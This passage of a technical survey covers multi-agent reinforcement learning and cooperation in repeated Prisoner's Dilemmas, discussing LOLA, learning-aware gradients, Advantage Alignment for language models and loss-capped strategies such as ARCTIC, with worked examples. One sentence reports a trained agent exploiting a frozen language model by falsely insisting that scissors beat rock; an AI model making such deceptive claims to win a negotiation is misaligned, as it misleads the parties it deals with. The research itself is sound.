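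Against a defector, amTFT averaged −14 points, while an unconditional cooperator averaged −56. A partner of amTFT averaged 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. When the researchers trained a new selfish agent against a fixed amTFT agent, it learned to cooperate, but a new agent trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that cooperating is the partner's best response whenever the agent is in its cooperative phase. The main condition is that the advantage of future cooperation over future defection exceeds the largest possible gain from cheating divided by the discount factor. In the running game, this requires a discount factor above 1/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. Two such agents cooperate from the first step and, by the theorem, are in a Nash equilibrium of the unmodified game. The proof assumes exact values, no noise,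 and a defecting policy that is itself an equilibrium even when played for a limited time. With learned policies and estimated debts, the result holds only approximately.

This agent's losses have no fixed limit, though, because it returns to cooperation after each punishment and a partner who always defects can exploit it again. In the example with k = 2, the agent would lose 1/4 every third round for as long as the game lasted. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, so that the phases of defection grow longer.

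### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA on the assumption that the opponent is also learning and that the agent can influence what the opponent learns. They included no hand-written rule for reciprocity and no added reward. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results in AI research, they did not expect the agents to rediscover tit-for-tat.

Write θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of the two agents' policies and V¹ and V² for their expected total payoffs. A naive learner changes θ¹ in whatever direction raises V¹(θ¹, θ²) fastest. A LOLA agent tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its payoff after the opponent has taken one naive learning step Δθ². With ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ², an approximation for small steps gives the update

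θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

Its parts have the following meaning:

- δ∇₁V¹ is the naive learner's update, with step size δ.
- ∇₂V¹ is how agent 1's payoff changes when agent 2's policy changes.
- ∇₁∇₂V² is how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns.
- η is the assumed size of agent 2's learning step.

The product of the last three is the shaping term. It moves agent 1 towards policies that lead agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

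Suppose that, in a long version of the running game, agent 2 currently cooperates half the time whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1's degree of reciprocity is zero. Becoming more reciprocal means cooperating more often after agent 2 cooperates, and each extra cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff by 1/4. Agent 2 cooperates in half the rounds, so the naive part of the update is −1/8, which pushes reciprocity down. But agent 1 gains 3/4 for each unit by which agent 2's rate of cooperation rises, and each unit of reciprocity adds 3/4 to what agent 2 gains by cooperating. The shaping term is therefore 9η/16, which outweighs the −1/8 if η is above 2/9. Agent 1 then learns to reciprocate, even though that lowers its payoff until agent 2 responds.

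In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners, and averaged a reward of −1.06 per round. In a version of the coin-collecting game, they took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's parameters from its behaviour.

The policies that LOLA agents usually reach are close to an equilibrium of the unmodified repeated game. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96, and with their payoffs a tit-for-tat pair is a Nash equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 1/2. A separate question is whether LOLA is an equilibrium among learning rules, so that neither agent would gain by switching to another rule. A naive learner facing a LOLA agent averaged −1.54 and would have averaged −1.04 if it had switched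 to LOLA. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, did slightly worse against a LOLA agent than LOLA itself did. These results suggest that neither of two LOLA agents would gain by switching to one of the other two rules, but Foerster and colleagues leave open whether an adversary with a broader search could exploit them.

The LOLA update can also lead agents away from equilibria. Each LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) explains that the shaping term can be nonzero even at a stable fixed point of the game, so LOLA agents may leave a point where naive learners would stay. The COLA method looks for updates that are consistent with each other. According to *LOQA* (2024), another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, mixes LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

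### Learning from many episodes

LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and the derivatives of the opponent's learning step. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) needs neither, because it lets the agent watch others learn. The agent plays many episodes in a row against the same partner and remembers all of them. The partner is a naive learner that updates its policy after each episode, using B games played in parallel.

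The agent's gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a | h) · (C + F)/B ]

The sum runs over every action a in all B games, and π(a | h) is the policy's probability of taking that action after the history h. C stands for the agent's rewards in that action's game from then until the end of the episode. F stands for its rewards in all B games in all later episodes. An action can affect only its own game until the episode ends. The partner then learns from the whole batch, so the action can affect every later game. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current episode and so lost most of the signal about the partner's learning.

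Meulemans and colleagues used this approach to work out why learning-awareness leads to cooperation. A learning-aware agent that trains only with naive learners learns extortion: it makes full cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping most of the gains. When two such agents then train against each other, they learn to cooperate. Learning-aware agents also learn to cooperate when each trains with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. But in a group of only learning-aware agents, all of them defect, because no agent can watch a partner learn from one episode to the next.

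The same account explains why LOLA agents do badly against each other when they look 20 learning steps ahead. When a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, the opponent it imagines is still similar to the real one, which is also trying to shape its partner. With 20 steps, each agent is effectively planning against a naive learner, so both attempt extortion.

Mutual unconditional defection is not a Nash equilibrium in the mixed group, because an agent can do better by teaching the naive learners to cooperate. It is still an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma itself. The training context has changed which behaviour is stable, as Roman and colleagues say of such methods. Training with that group settles on cooperation, but Meulemans and colleagues do not prove that the resulting policies are best responses to each other in the deployed game.

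They also tested the method in a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can temporarily freeze each other by "zapping". Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less.

### Cooperation from varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) shows that agents can learn to cooperate without separate naive learners or any special gradient. The agents play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy is defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round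 and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents aren't told which kind of partner they have, so they must work it out from how the partner plays.

The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, and with Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards of a game. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then favours the actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. Both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents across 10 random seeds.

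Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection in two ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters:

- In one, the agent was told at the start which fixed strategy it faced, or that its partner was another learner.
- In the other, the agent trained only with another learner and never met the fixed strategies. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the games used to pretrain the network with random actions, so that comparison changes two things at once. A2C has no pretraining, and it collapsed as well.

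Further experiments tested each link in the proposed explanation. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during an episode and adapt to it. This is in-context learning, in which the agent's behaviour changes while its parameters stay the same. A new agent, trained against this agent with its parameters frozen, learned to extort it by exploiting its tendency to adapt. When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, their attempts to shape each other's behaviour led both towards cooperation.

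With varied partners, the agent has to adapt during play, which lets others influence it. An agent that already knows who it faces doesn't need to adapt, so its partner has no adaptation to influence. This would explain why telling agents about their partners had the same effect as removing the variety.

The evidence for the last link is stronger for PPI than for A2C. Pairs of A2C agents that started from extortion moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. All the experiments used small networks in a single two-player game.

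The cooperation that Weis and colleagues found cannot be an exact Nash equilibrium of the game the agents played. When both players know that a Prisoner's Dilemma will last 100 rounds, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. The researchers chose 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, and the cooperation may be close to an equilibrium. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the best an agent can do is cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gains it 1 point over the whole game, or 1/4 with the running payoffs. A tit-for-tat pair is therefore an ε-equilibrium with a small ε per round. Methods that are supposed to make cooperation an equilibrium may thus get only near one, which is also how Roman and colleagues describe their own safe policies.

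Weis and colleagues analyse where PPI can converge. At a "predictive equilibrium", no agent can improve its predictions of the games that the agents are playing. Even if those predictions are perfect, an agent may be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes. Two agents that always cooperate could satisfy the definition if each wrongly expected the worst possible payoff after any defection. That would not be a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could gain by defecting. Their cooperation could then end as soon as one tried defecting and learned this.

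Wolfe and Plotkin found that varied learning rates can help cooperation even if agents remember only the last round and do not consider how others learn. They simulated 2,500 such naive learners, each playing all the others. The population ended up always defecting when everyone learned at the same rate, but when the rates varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Learners first became unforgiving in both cases, but with varied rates, the slow learners stayed highly reciprocal long enough that the rest did better by cooperating.

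At that resting point, generous tit-for-tat would forgive two-thirds of defections in the running game. Its degree of reciprocity would be 1/3, just enough for a partner to earn the same from cooperating as from defecting. Two such players form a Nash equilibrium in a very long game, but only a weak one, since neither would lose anything by defecting.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses varied partners to train the learning rule itself. Its method, DUOS, starts with a mix of 40% self-play, 40% naive learners, 10% partners that almost always cooperate and 10% that almost always defect. DUOS rewards a rule for the payoff it earns over 100 matches, then adds opponents trained to exploit that rule. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoff table. It ranked first in a tournament against earlier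 shaping methods, both overall and in self-play. But in the self-play part of training, DUOS credits both agents with their average payoff, so some of their cooperation may come from this shared reward rather than from shaping.

### Language models

LOLA is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage A¹ for the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ at time t with

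A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

where A² is the other player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, the update favours actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, the update favours actions that hurt the other player. The result resembles tit-for-tat, but the agent responds to gains and losses and not to particular moves. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds up the same term over all the other players.

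Piche and colleagues first trained several open-weight models with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each player maximised its own reward. All of them became greedy, including models that had previously learned to cooperate from human text.

They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. One of their tests, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide coins that are usually worth more to one of them. Each player knows only half of what determines who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before making simultaneous proposals. Average rewards per round were:

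| Player | Partner | Player's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Without the added term (β = 0), every run became greedy, even though the agent still practised against earlier versions of itself, so a variety of opponents was not enough on its own. It did help in a similar game without messages, where rewards fell from 111 to 83 when the researchers removed the earlier versions.

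The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs still became greedy, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed output. Training also requires the other players' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

Piche and colleagues tested whether cooperating with the finished agent is a best response by freezing it and training a new selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to cooperate, but an agent trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The result is good evidence that the trained policy gives its partner a reason to cooperate in the unmodified game, but it does not establish an equilibrium, because a different search might have found a profitable deviation. The researchers also offer no worst-case guarantee, and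 their agent still earned a little less against greedy opponents than a greedy agent would have.

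## Cooperating while capping the possible loss

A company that releases an agent among other companies' agents usually can't fine those agents or control their training. Building an agent that reciprocates protects the company only partly, because a persistent defector can exploit an agent like Lerer and Peysakhovich's without limit.

The company can control how much its own agent puts at risk. Roman and colleagues argue that developers would deploy a cooperative agent out of self-interest if its safety is approximately guaranteed. The guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, so the developer can act alone, without their consent or a forecast of their behaviour. A contract or a mediator, by contrast, has no effect until others join.

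The strength of this argument depends on how much the guarantee restricts cooperation. In a single round of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the restriction is severe, because an ε-safe player can cooperate with probability at most 4ε. Repeated play makes it much looser, since an agent can risk what it has already won.

### A budget that follows results

The idea began in competitive games. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced ε-safe strategies to protect agents that predict an opponent's behaviour and play the best response. A simple agent of this type assumes that its opponent picks each move with a fixed frequency. An opponent who knows this can work out the agent's next move and beat it every time. Better models reduce the problem but can't remove it, because a perfect model of another perfect modeller would have to contain a model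 of itself, and so on without end.

Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, leaves the prediction alone and limits how far the agent can act on it. In each round t, the agent chooses the policy π that its model M rates highest among the policies that are ε-safe for the current ε. It then updates ε:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + V(π, a) − v

Here a is the action the opponent took, V(π, a) is the policy's expected payoff against that action, and v is the safety value. The budget grows when the agent does better than v and shrinks when it does worse. The function f adds a small allowance every round and can be any positive function whose average over time falls to zero.

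A worst-case opponent takes the whole budget in every round, so the agent can lose only the new allowance in the next one. The total loss over any number of rounds is therefore at most the sum of the allowances, and the average loss per round falls to zero. McCracken and Bowling used f(t) = β/t, where β is the gap between the safety value and the lowest possible payoff. In the running game β is 1/4, so the agent could lose up to 1.3 in 100 rounds and 2.4 in 10,000, and this total keeps growing without limit. *BL-WoLF*, a framework for limiting losses while an agent learns a zero-sum game, warns that a slow learner can lose a lot in total even if it loses little at a time. An allowance that halves every round also meets McCracken and Bowling's conditions, and would keep the total below a fixed limit.

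The algorithm was tested on 24 programs from a Rock-Paper-Scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. Every program played 1,000 games against each of the others, with and without the safety layer. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with the layer, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest program's score rose from −19,674 to 101, while the strongest program's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. RussRocker4, a middling program, lost to the champion by 519 points without the layer and by 14 with it, but still beat weak opponents by as much as before.

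McCracken and Bowling compare the method to insurance. It doesn't help an agent that already predicts its opponent well, and usually lowers that agent's score by a few points per match, but it prevents disastrous losses against opponents that the agent can't predict. A developer who doesn't know which opponents their agent will meet has good reason to accept the slightly lower score.

### Risking only what the agent has won

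Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, object that Safe Policy Selection is fully safe only in the limit of infinite play, while real games are finite. They credit Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, with solving this problem. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit its opponents without risking the value of the game, but they disproved this in the 2015 paper.

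The method "risk what you've won in expectation" removes the allowance for expected loss below the safety value. The agent starts with a budget of zero and plays an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game is also fully safe. The budget grows only when the opponent makes a "gift", which is play that isn't a best response to the agent's equilibrium strategy. The agent can then risk up to its budget to exploit the opponent. Even if it loses everything it has won, its expected total is still no lower than the safety value would give it.

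The words "in expectation" matter. Suppose that in the running game, an agent with a budget of 0.01 cooperates with probability 0.04, and its opponent always defects. The agent's expected loss in the first round is 0.04 × 1/4 = 0.01. If it subtracts this expected loss, its budget is gone and it never cooperates again. If it counts only actual results, it will probably defect in the first round, lose nothing and keep its budget, so it will take the same chance each round until it cooperates. In a long game, it will almost certainly cooperate at some point and lose 1/4, which is 25 times its budget.

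Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best of Both Worlds* that Ganzfried and Sandholm do not prove how much an agent will win from a weak opponent, and they provide such a guarantee for symmetric zero-sum games. Their agent mixes the safe strategy with a learning algorithm, and doubles the weight on the learner whenever the safe strategy seems to be doing badly. Its expected loss stays below a constant however long the game lasts, while its winnings against an opponent with a fixed weakness grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The full guarantee requires the safe strategy to use every action some of the time, as it does in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

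A gift can be deliberate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas in a zero-sum game it is a mistake. The agent's equilibrium strategy is to defect, and a partner that cooperates anyway gives up 1/4 to raise the agent's payoff by 3/4. A fully safe agent can then cooperate in return, because the 3/4 it gained offsets the 1/4 it would lose in each of three rounds of unreturned cooperation.

### Learning which partner it has

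An agent can also try to identify what kind of partner it has and fall back on a safe policy if it can't. Chakraborty and Stone (2010) built such an agent, CMLeS, in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*. It aims to play near-optimally against any opponent whose behaviour depends only on the last K rounds, where K is unknown but no higher than a limit the designer sets. Tit-for-tat is such an opponent, with K = 1.

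CMLeS first plays its part in an equilibrium and checks whether the others behave like copies of itself. Once it is certain that they don't, it proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps a separate statistical model of the opponent for each possible memory length.
2. It looks for the shortest memory length beyond which longer ones no longer improve the predictions by more than chance would explain.
3. If it finds one, it treats the opponent as a fixed environment and uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy against it.
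4. If it finds none, it plays the maximin strategy, which guarantees the safety value.

An agent has a selfish reason to cooperate with a reciprocating partner, because cooperation earns more in the long run. Chakraborty and Stone tested the CMLeS algorithm in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where the other two players cooperated unless CMLeS had defected in any of the last five rounds. CMLeS identified their memory length in about 2,000 steps and played almost optimally after about 16,000.

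CMLeS's safety guarantee is weaker than that of Safe Policy Selection. It covers only where play ends up and doesn't cap the agent's losses before then, when the agent can lose 1/4 each time it experiments with cooperation. It also doesn't cover an opponent that knows exactly how CMLeS makes decisions and plans to fool it, which is the opponent a cautious developer would worry about most. CMLeS also can't handle partners that never forgive, because the agent can discover that a partner will punish a single defection forever only by defecting, and by then it is too late to cooperate.

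In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of CMLeS do no better than two ordinary selfish learners. When the paper's version of CMLeS plays against itself, it converges to an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in this case is mutual defection. Chakraborty and Stone say it would be straightforward to adapt the algorithm to converge to other equilibria of the repeated game.

### Why a cap alone does not produce cooperation

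Safe Policy Selection would never cooperate in the running game, however large its budget. It chooses whatever earns the most against the predicted opponent, and defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating against any prediction. Low-regret learners, such as the one in Müller and colleagues' method, have the same problem. Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by playing some fixed strategy against the same moves. This comparison holds the partner's moves fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the partner cooperated because the agent did.

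Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, adapted safe play to games where the players' interests partly coincide. They point out that in such games the safety constraint can fail to rule out any policy. If the opponent has a punishing move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case, so all policies count as safe and the agent just acts on its prediction.

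A selfish opponent and a hostile one also no longer behave alike, so Damer and Gini's method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS), has a separate setting for each. The agent assumes that the opponent will follow the prediction with probability w and will otherwise play the best response to the agent's own policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose worst-case payoff is no more than r below the safety value. The agent estimates w from how well each assumption explains the opponent's past moves and updates r by the rule from Safe Policy Selection.

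A five-move version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others give both a penalty, illustrates the choice of w. Suppose the agent predicts Rock, and r is high enough not to matter. When w is below 0.6, the agent mixes two moves and earns 0.7 whether the prediction is right or the opponent plays its best response. Above 0.6, the agent relies entirely on the prediction and earns 1.5 if it is right but −0.5 against a best-responding opponent. The switch happens at 0.6 because, relative to mixing, a gain of 0.8 with probability 0.6 balances a loss of 1.2 with probability 0.4.

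In experiments of 100 rounds, RSRS took about 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a best-responding opponent and then profited from it. Against a hostile opponent, it eventually retreated to the maximin strategy. It adjusted more slowly to an opponent that watched for 50 rounds before exploiting what it had seen, because by then the agent had built up a very large risk budget and was confident in its old prediction. A budget without a ceiling therefore lets a patient opponent take more, although the agent's total remains above the floor.

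RSRS can't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because it never chooses a dominated action, as Damer explains in *Identifying and Responding to Cooperative Actions in General-sum Normal Form Games*. Damer proposes that the agent value a share A of its partner's payoff and adjust A to match how cooperative the partner seems. In the running game, the partner gains three times what the agent gives up by cooperating, so an agent with A above 1/3 would cooperate. Pairs of agents that reciprocated in this way soon learned to cooperate in randomly generated games. But they had no worst-case guarantee, and Damer left combining this method with RSRS to future work.

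### ARCTIC

Roman and colleagues combine a cap on losses with a reason to cooperate in an algorithm called Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation (ARCTIC). They call the ε budget "risk capital" and treat cooperation as an investment that may yield a return.

ARCTIC uses policy-conditioned beliefs, which are functions that give the opponent's strategy for each strategy the agent might choose, as if the opponent could see the agent's choice and react. An ordinary belief only assigns probabilities to what the opponent will do. The players still move at the same time, and Roman and colleagues stress that the function is only a mathematical convenience. It lets them describe hostile and friendly opponents in the same terms.

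The adversarial belief, pᴬ, is that the opponent will respond to any strategy in the most damaging way. The best reply to this belief is the maximin strategy, which in the running game means defecting.

The cooperation-promoting belief, pᶜ, is that the opponent will reward cooperation in later rounds. If the agent cooperates with probability at least x now, the opponent will cooperate at a rate β⁺ from the next round on, and otherwise at a lower rate β⁻. This resembles a belief that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, except that the opponent responds to the agent's probability of cooperating rather than to its action.

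The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set ε to 0, β⁺ to 1 and β⁻ to 0, and take the safety value v as known.
2. Form the mixed belief p = (1 − ε)pᴬ + εpᶜ.
3. Play the policy that does best if p is true.
4. Add to ε the policy's expected payoff against the opponent's strategy, minus v. If the result is more than 1, set ε to 1.
5. Return to step 2.

With no capital, the agent treats its opponent as an enemy and defects. As its capital grows, the agent gives more weight to the possibility that its cooperation will be returned, until cooperating becomes the best reply to its mixed belief. If the opponent then defects, the capital falls and the agent becomes more cautious. After a long record of good behaviour, the agent can overlook an occasional defection. The ceiling of 1 limits how much an opponent can take by building up trust and then betraying it. In the running game, the agent could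 cooperate without return for at most four rounds after such a betrayal, however long the good behaviour had lasted.

So ε is both an amount of payoff that the agent can tolerate losing and the probability it assigns to having a reciprocating partner. Roman and colleagues link the two by proving that, when payoffs are between 0 and 1, the best reply to a belief that differs from the adversarial one by at most ε is ε-safe.

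That assumption causes a problem when the agent looks ahead. The paper's condition for cooperating in a given round compares the loss in that round with the expected gain in all later ones. With Roman and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9 and about 100 rounds left, the condition in the running game reduces to α ≤ 27ε, where α is the probability of cooperating. But a policy is ε-safe in a single round only if α ≤ 4ε. As written, the condition would have an agent with x = 1 and a capital of 0.04 cooperate with certainty and risk losing 1/4.

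The mismatch arises because the discounted total over 100 rounds can vary by about 10, not 1. According to a footnote in the paper, the safety margin grows in proportion to the range of payoffs, but the algorithm corrects only for the range in one round. A designer can restore the cap by dividing the weight on pᶜ by the full range, or by never letting α exceed 4ε.

### What the cap costs in a long game

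Roman and colleagues' Proposition 5 concerns what an ε-safe agent gives up against a cooperation-promoting partner. Write Vᶜ for the agent's expected total over N rounds with such a partner, and V\* for the highest total that any policy could get. The proposition states that

V\* − Vᶜ ≥ (I/N)V\* − dε(1 − Φᴵ⁺¹)/(1 − Φ)

The other symbols have these meanings:

- d is how much the agent's expected payoff rises for each unit of cooperation in the previous round.
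- Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2, with C = d/(P − S), is the rate at which cooperation can grow.
- I is the length of the build-up phase, −log_Φ(ε) rounded up, or N if that is smaller.

The growth rate comes from the budget. An agent that cooperates with probability α risks α(P − S), so α can't exceed its capital divided by P − S. The capital consists of the initial ε plus all past returns, and each return depends on how much the agent cooperated one round earlier. The limit on cooperation in round k is therefore

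αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + Cαₖ₋₂

When C = 1, this rule generates the Fibonacci numbers, and Φ is the golden ratio. Growth is exponential for any positive C, so the length of the build-up phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. After that phase the agent cooperates fully, so playing safely causes no further loss, however long the game lasts.

The proof contains two errors. One is that it starts the sequence at α₀ = ε, although the paper defines α₀ as ε/(P − S). In the running game P − S is 1/4, so the agent starts at 4ε. If the partner cooperates at the agent's rate from the previous round, d is about 1/2, so C = Φ = 2. With ε = 0.01, the build-up phase lasts seven rounds under the printed formula and five under the corrected one.

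The other slip is that the last step of the proof leaves out the safety value that the agent earns during the build-up. An agent with ε = 0 never cooperates, so its build-up phase lasts the entire game, and the formula implies that it earns nothing. But an agent that always defects gets at least 1/4 per round. The first term should therefore be Id, which counts only the gains from cooperation that the agent misses.

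Neither slip affects the main conclusion. Under the proposition's assumptions, the corrected sequence for ε = 0.01 is 0.04, 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.44, 0.84 and 1. Compared with full cooperation from the start, the agent loses about 2.2 points in total, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. Mutual cooperation yields 75 points over 100 rounds.

### A simple rule for the running game

A rule simpler than ARCTIC uses the same mechanism without any beliefs. The agent starts with capital K = ε and cooperates with probability 4K, or with certainty if K is at least 1/4. After each round, it subtracts 1/4 from its expected payoff and adds the result to K.

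This agent can never lose more than ε in total, whatever the opponent does and however long it plays. Its capital K equals ε plus everything it has won or lost relative to 1/4 per round, so its loss exceeds ε only if K becomes negative. That can't happen, because an agent that cooperates with probability α falls at most α/4 below the safety value in a round, and the rule keeps α/4 at or below K.

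Suppose that two such agents meet, each with ε = 0.01, and that each can see the probability with which the other cooperates. If both cooperate with probability α, each expects α/2 more than the safety value. Since α = 4K, the capital triples every round until both cooperate fully:

| Round | Capital | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
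| 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.75 |

Over the whole game, each agent gets 1.24 less than if both had cooperated from the start. Making the agents far more cautious adds little delay. With ε equal to one millionth, they would cooperate fully from round 13.

Against a constant defector, the same agent loses its 0.01 in the first round and defects from then on.

An agent that starts with no capital can still cooperate with a partner who cooperates first. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent defects in the first round while the partner cooperates, which raises the agent's capital to 3/4. In the second round, the agent cooperates while the partner retaliates for the earlier defection. The agent's capital drops to 1/2, which is enough for it to keep cooperating. From the third round on, both cooperate. This agent is safe in the strict sense, and over a long game it cooperates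 in almost every round.

Two agents that both start with no capital never begin to cooperate, since each must receive something from the other before it can risk giving anything. The same is true of two ARCTIC agents if no actions are random. In Roman and colleagues' simulations of the two matrix games, 5% of actions were random, so the agents occasionally cooperated by accident. This gave their partners some initial capital, and cooperation between two ARCTIC agents slowly grew.

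But an agent that relies on accidents to start cooperation keeps losing to a constant defector for as long as they play. If it cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds, it loses 0.0125 per round, or 1.25 over 100 rounds. A small initial capital can also start cooperation, and the agent can lose it only once. Roman and colleagues also suggest giving up perfect safety in the first round, and the ARCTIC agents they trained by reinforcement learning cooperated more with each other when they started with some capital.

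### When nobody knows the safety value

All these budgets measure gains and losses relative to the safety value, which is easy to calculate for a two-by-two table but which nobody can calculate for a car in city traffic. Roman and colleagues name this difficulty and the need for a clear definition of cooperation as obstacles to using ARCTIC in larger environments. Their reinforcement-learning version also uses the safety value to judge cooperation, counting a player as cooperating when that player's rewards are above it.

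If the agent doesn't know the payoffs, it can estimate them as it plays. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) proves a limit on how far such a learner can fall below the maximin value against any opponent. The limit holds with high probability, so a developer would have to accept a small chance of a larger loss.

In large games such as poker, players know the rules but can't compute an exactly safe strategy. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the safety value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing fixed strategy. The agent plays that strategy until it has received enough gifts to cover the possible loss from deviating. This still guarantees a minimum payoff, but only as high as the original strategy's worst case. For an agent that starts with unconditional cooperation, that minimum would be 0 in the running game.

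Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, consider the usual safety standard too strict for imperfect-information games. When a game is too complex to solve, even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone can be exploited, so the paper proposes a looser standard called adaptation safety.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also starts from an existing strategy with a certified worst case. The agent may deviate only to strategies whose worst case is at most a fixed amount ρ lower, even when it is just testing how the opponent responds. This rule is simple to check, but ρ applies to each strategy the agent plays, not to the whole interaction. An agent that used all of ρ in each of 1,000 games could lose 1,000ρ, whereas an agent with risk capital can lose its initial ε only once.

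## How the length of play and what agents can see set the price of safety

Roman and colleagues accept that cooperating always carries some risk but argue that the trade-off between safety and cooperation "is not severe". But in a single round of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the 4ε limit on cooperation means two ε-safe agents can average at most 1/4 + 2ε each. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.27, compared with 0.75 for mutual cooperation.

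Roman and colleagues themselves call the choice in the first round "fairly stark". Their argument is about long games, where it holds up well as long as agents can see enough of what their partners are doing.

### Tit-for-tat from both directions

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, so if its partner defects, it gets 1/4 less than the safety value of 1/4 per round. It then defects until the partner cooperates, which gives it 3/4 more than the safety value. The partner has to give back three times what it took before it can take anything again, so tit-for-tat's total never falls more than 1/4 below the total safety value. Over 100 rounds, that is an average loss of at most 0.0025 per round.

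The allowance that permits one act of cooperation in a single round also permits any amount of cooperation with a reciprocating partner in a long game. The possible loss stays at 1/4, while the gain grows by 1/2 every round.

Designers who want cooperation to be an equilibrium can also use tit-for-tat, since two players using it are in equilibrium when the chance γ of another round is at least 1/3. Greed (T − R) sets this threshold, while fear (P − S) sets the cap on losses. With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold rises to 2/3 and the cap is 1, half of what a round of mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection.

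Repetition also creates many other equilibria. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any payoffs the game can produce are the outcome of some equilibrium, as long as every player gets more than its safety value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives a version in which the players can cooperate in any fraction of the rounds, including none. An agent that knows only that cooperation is an equilibrium still doesn't know whether its partner will cooperate.

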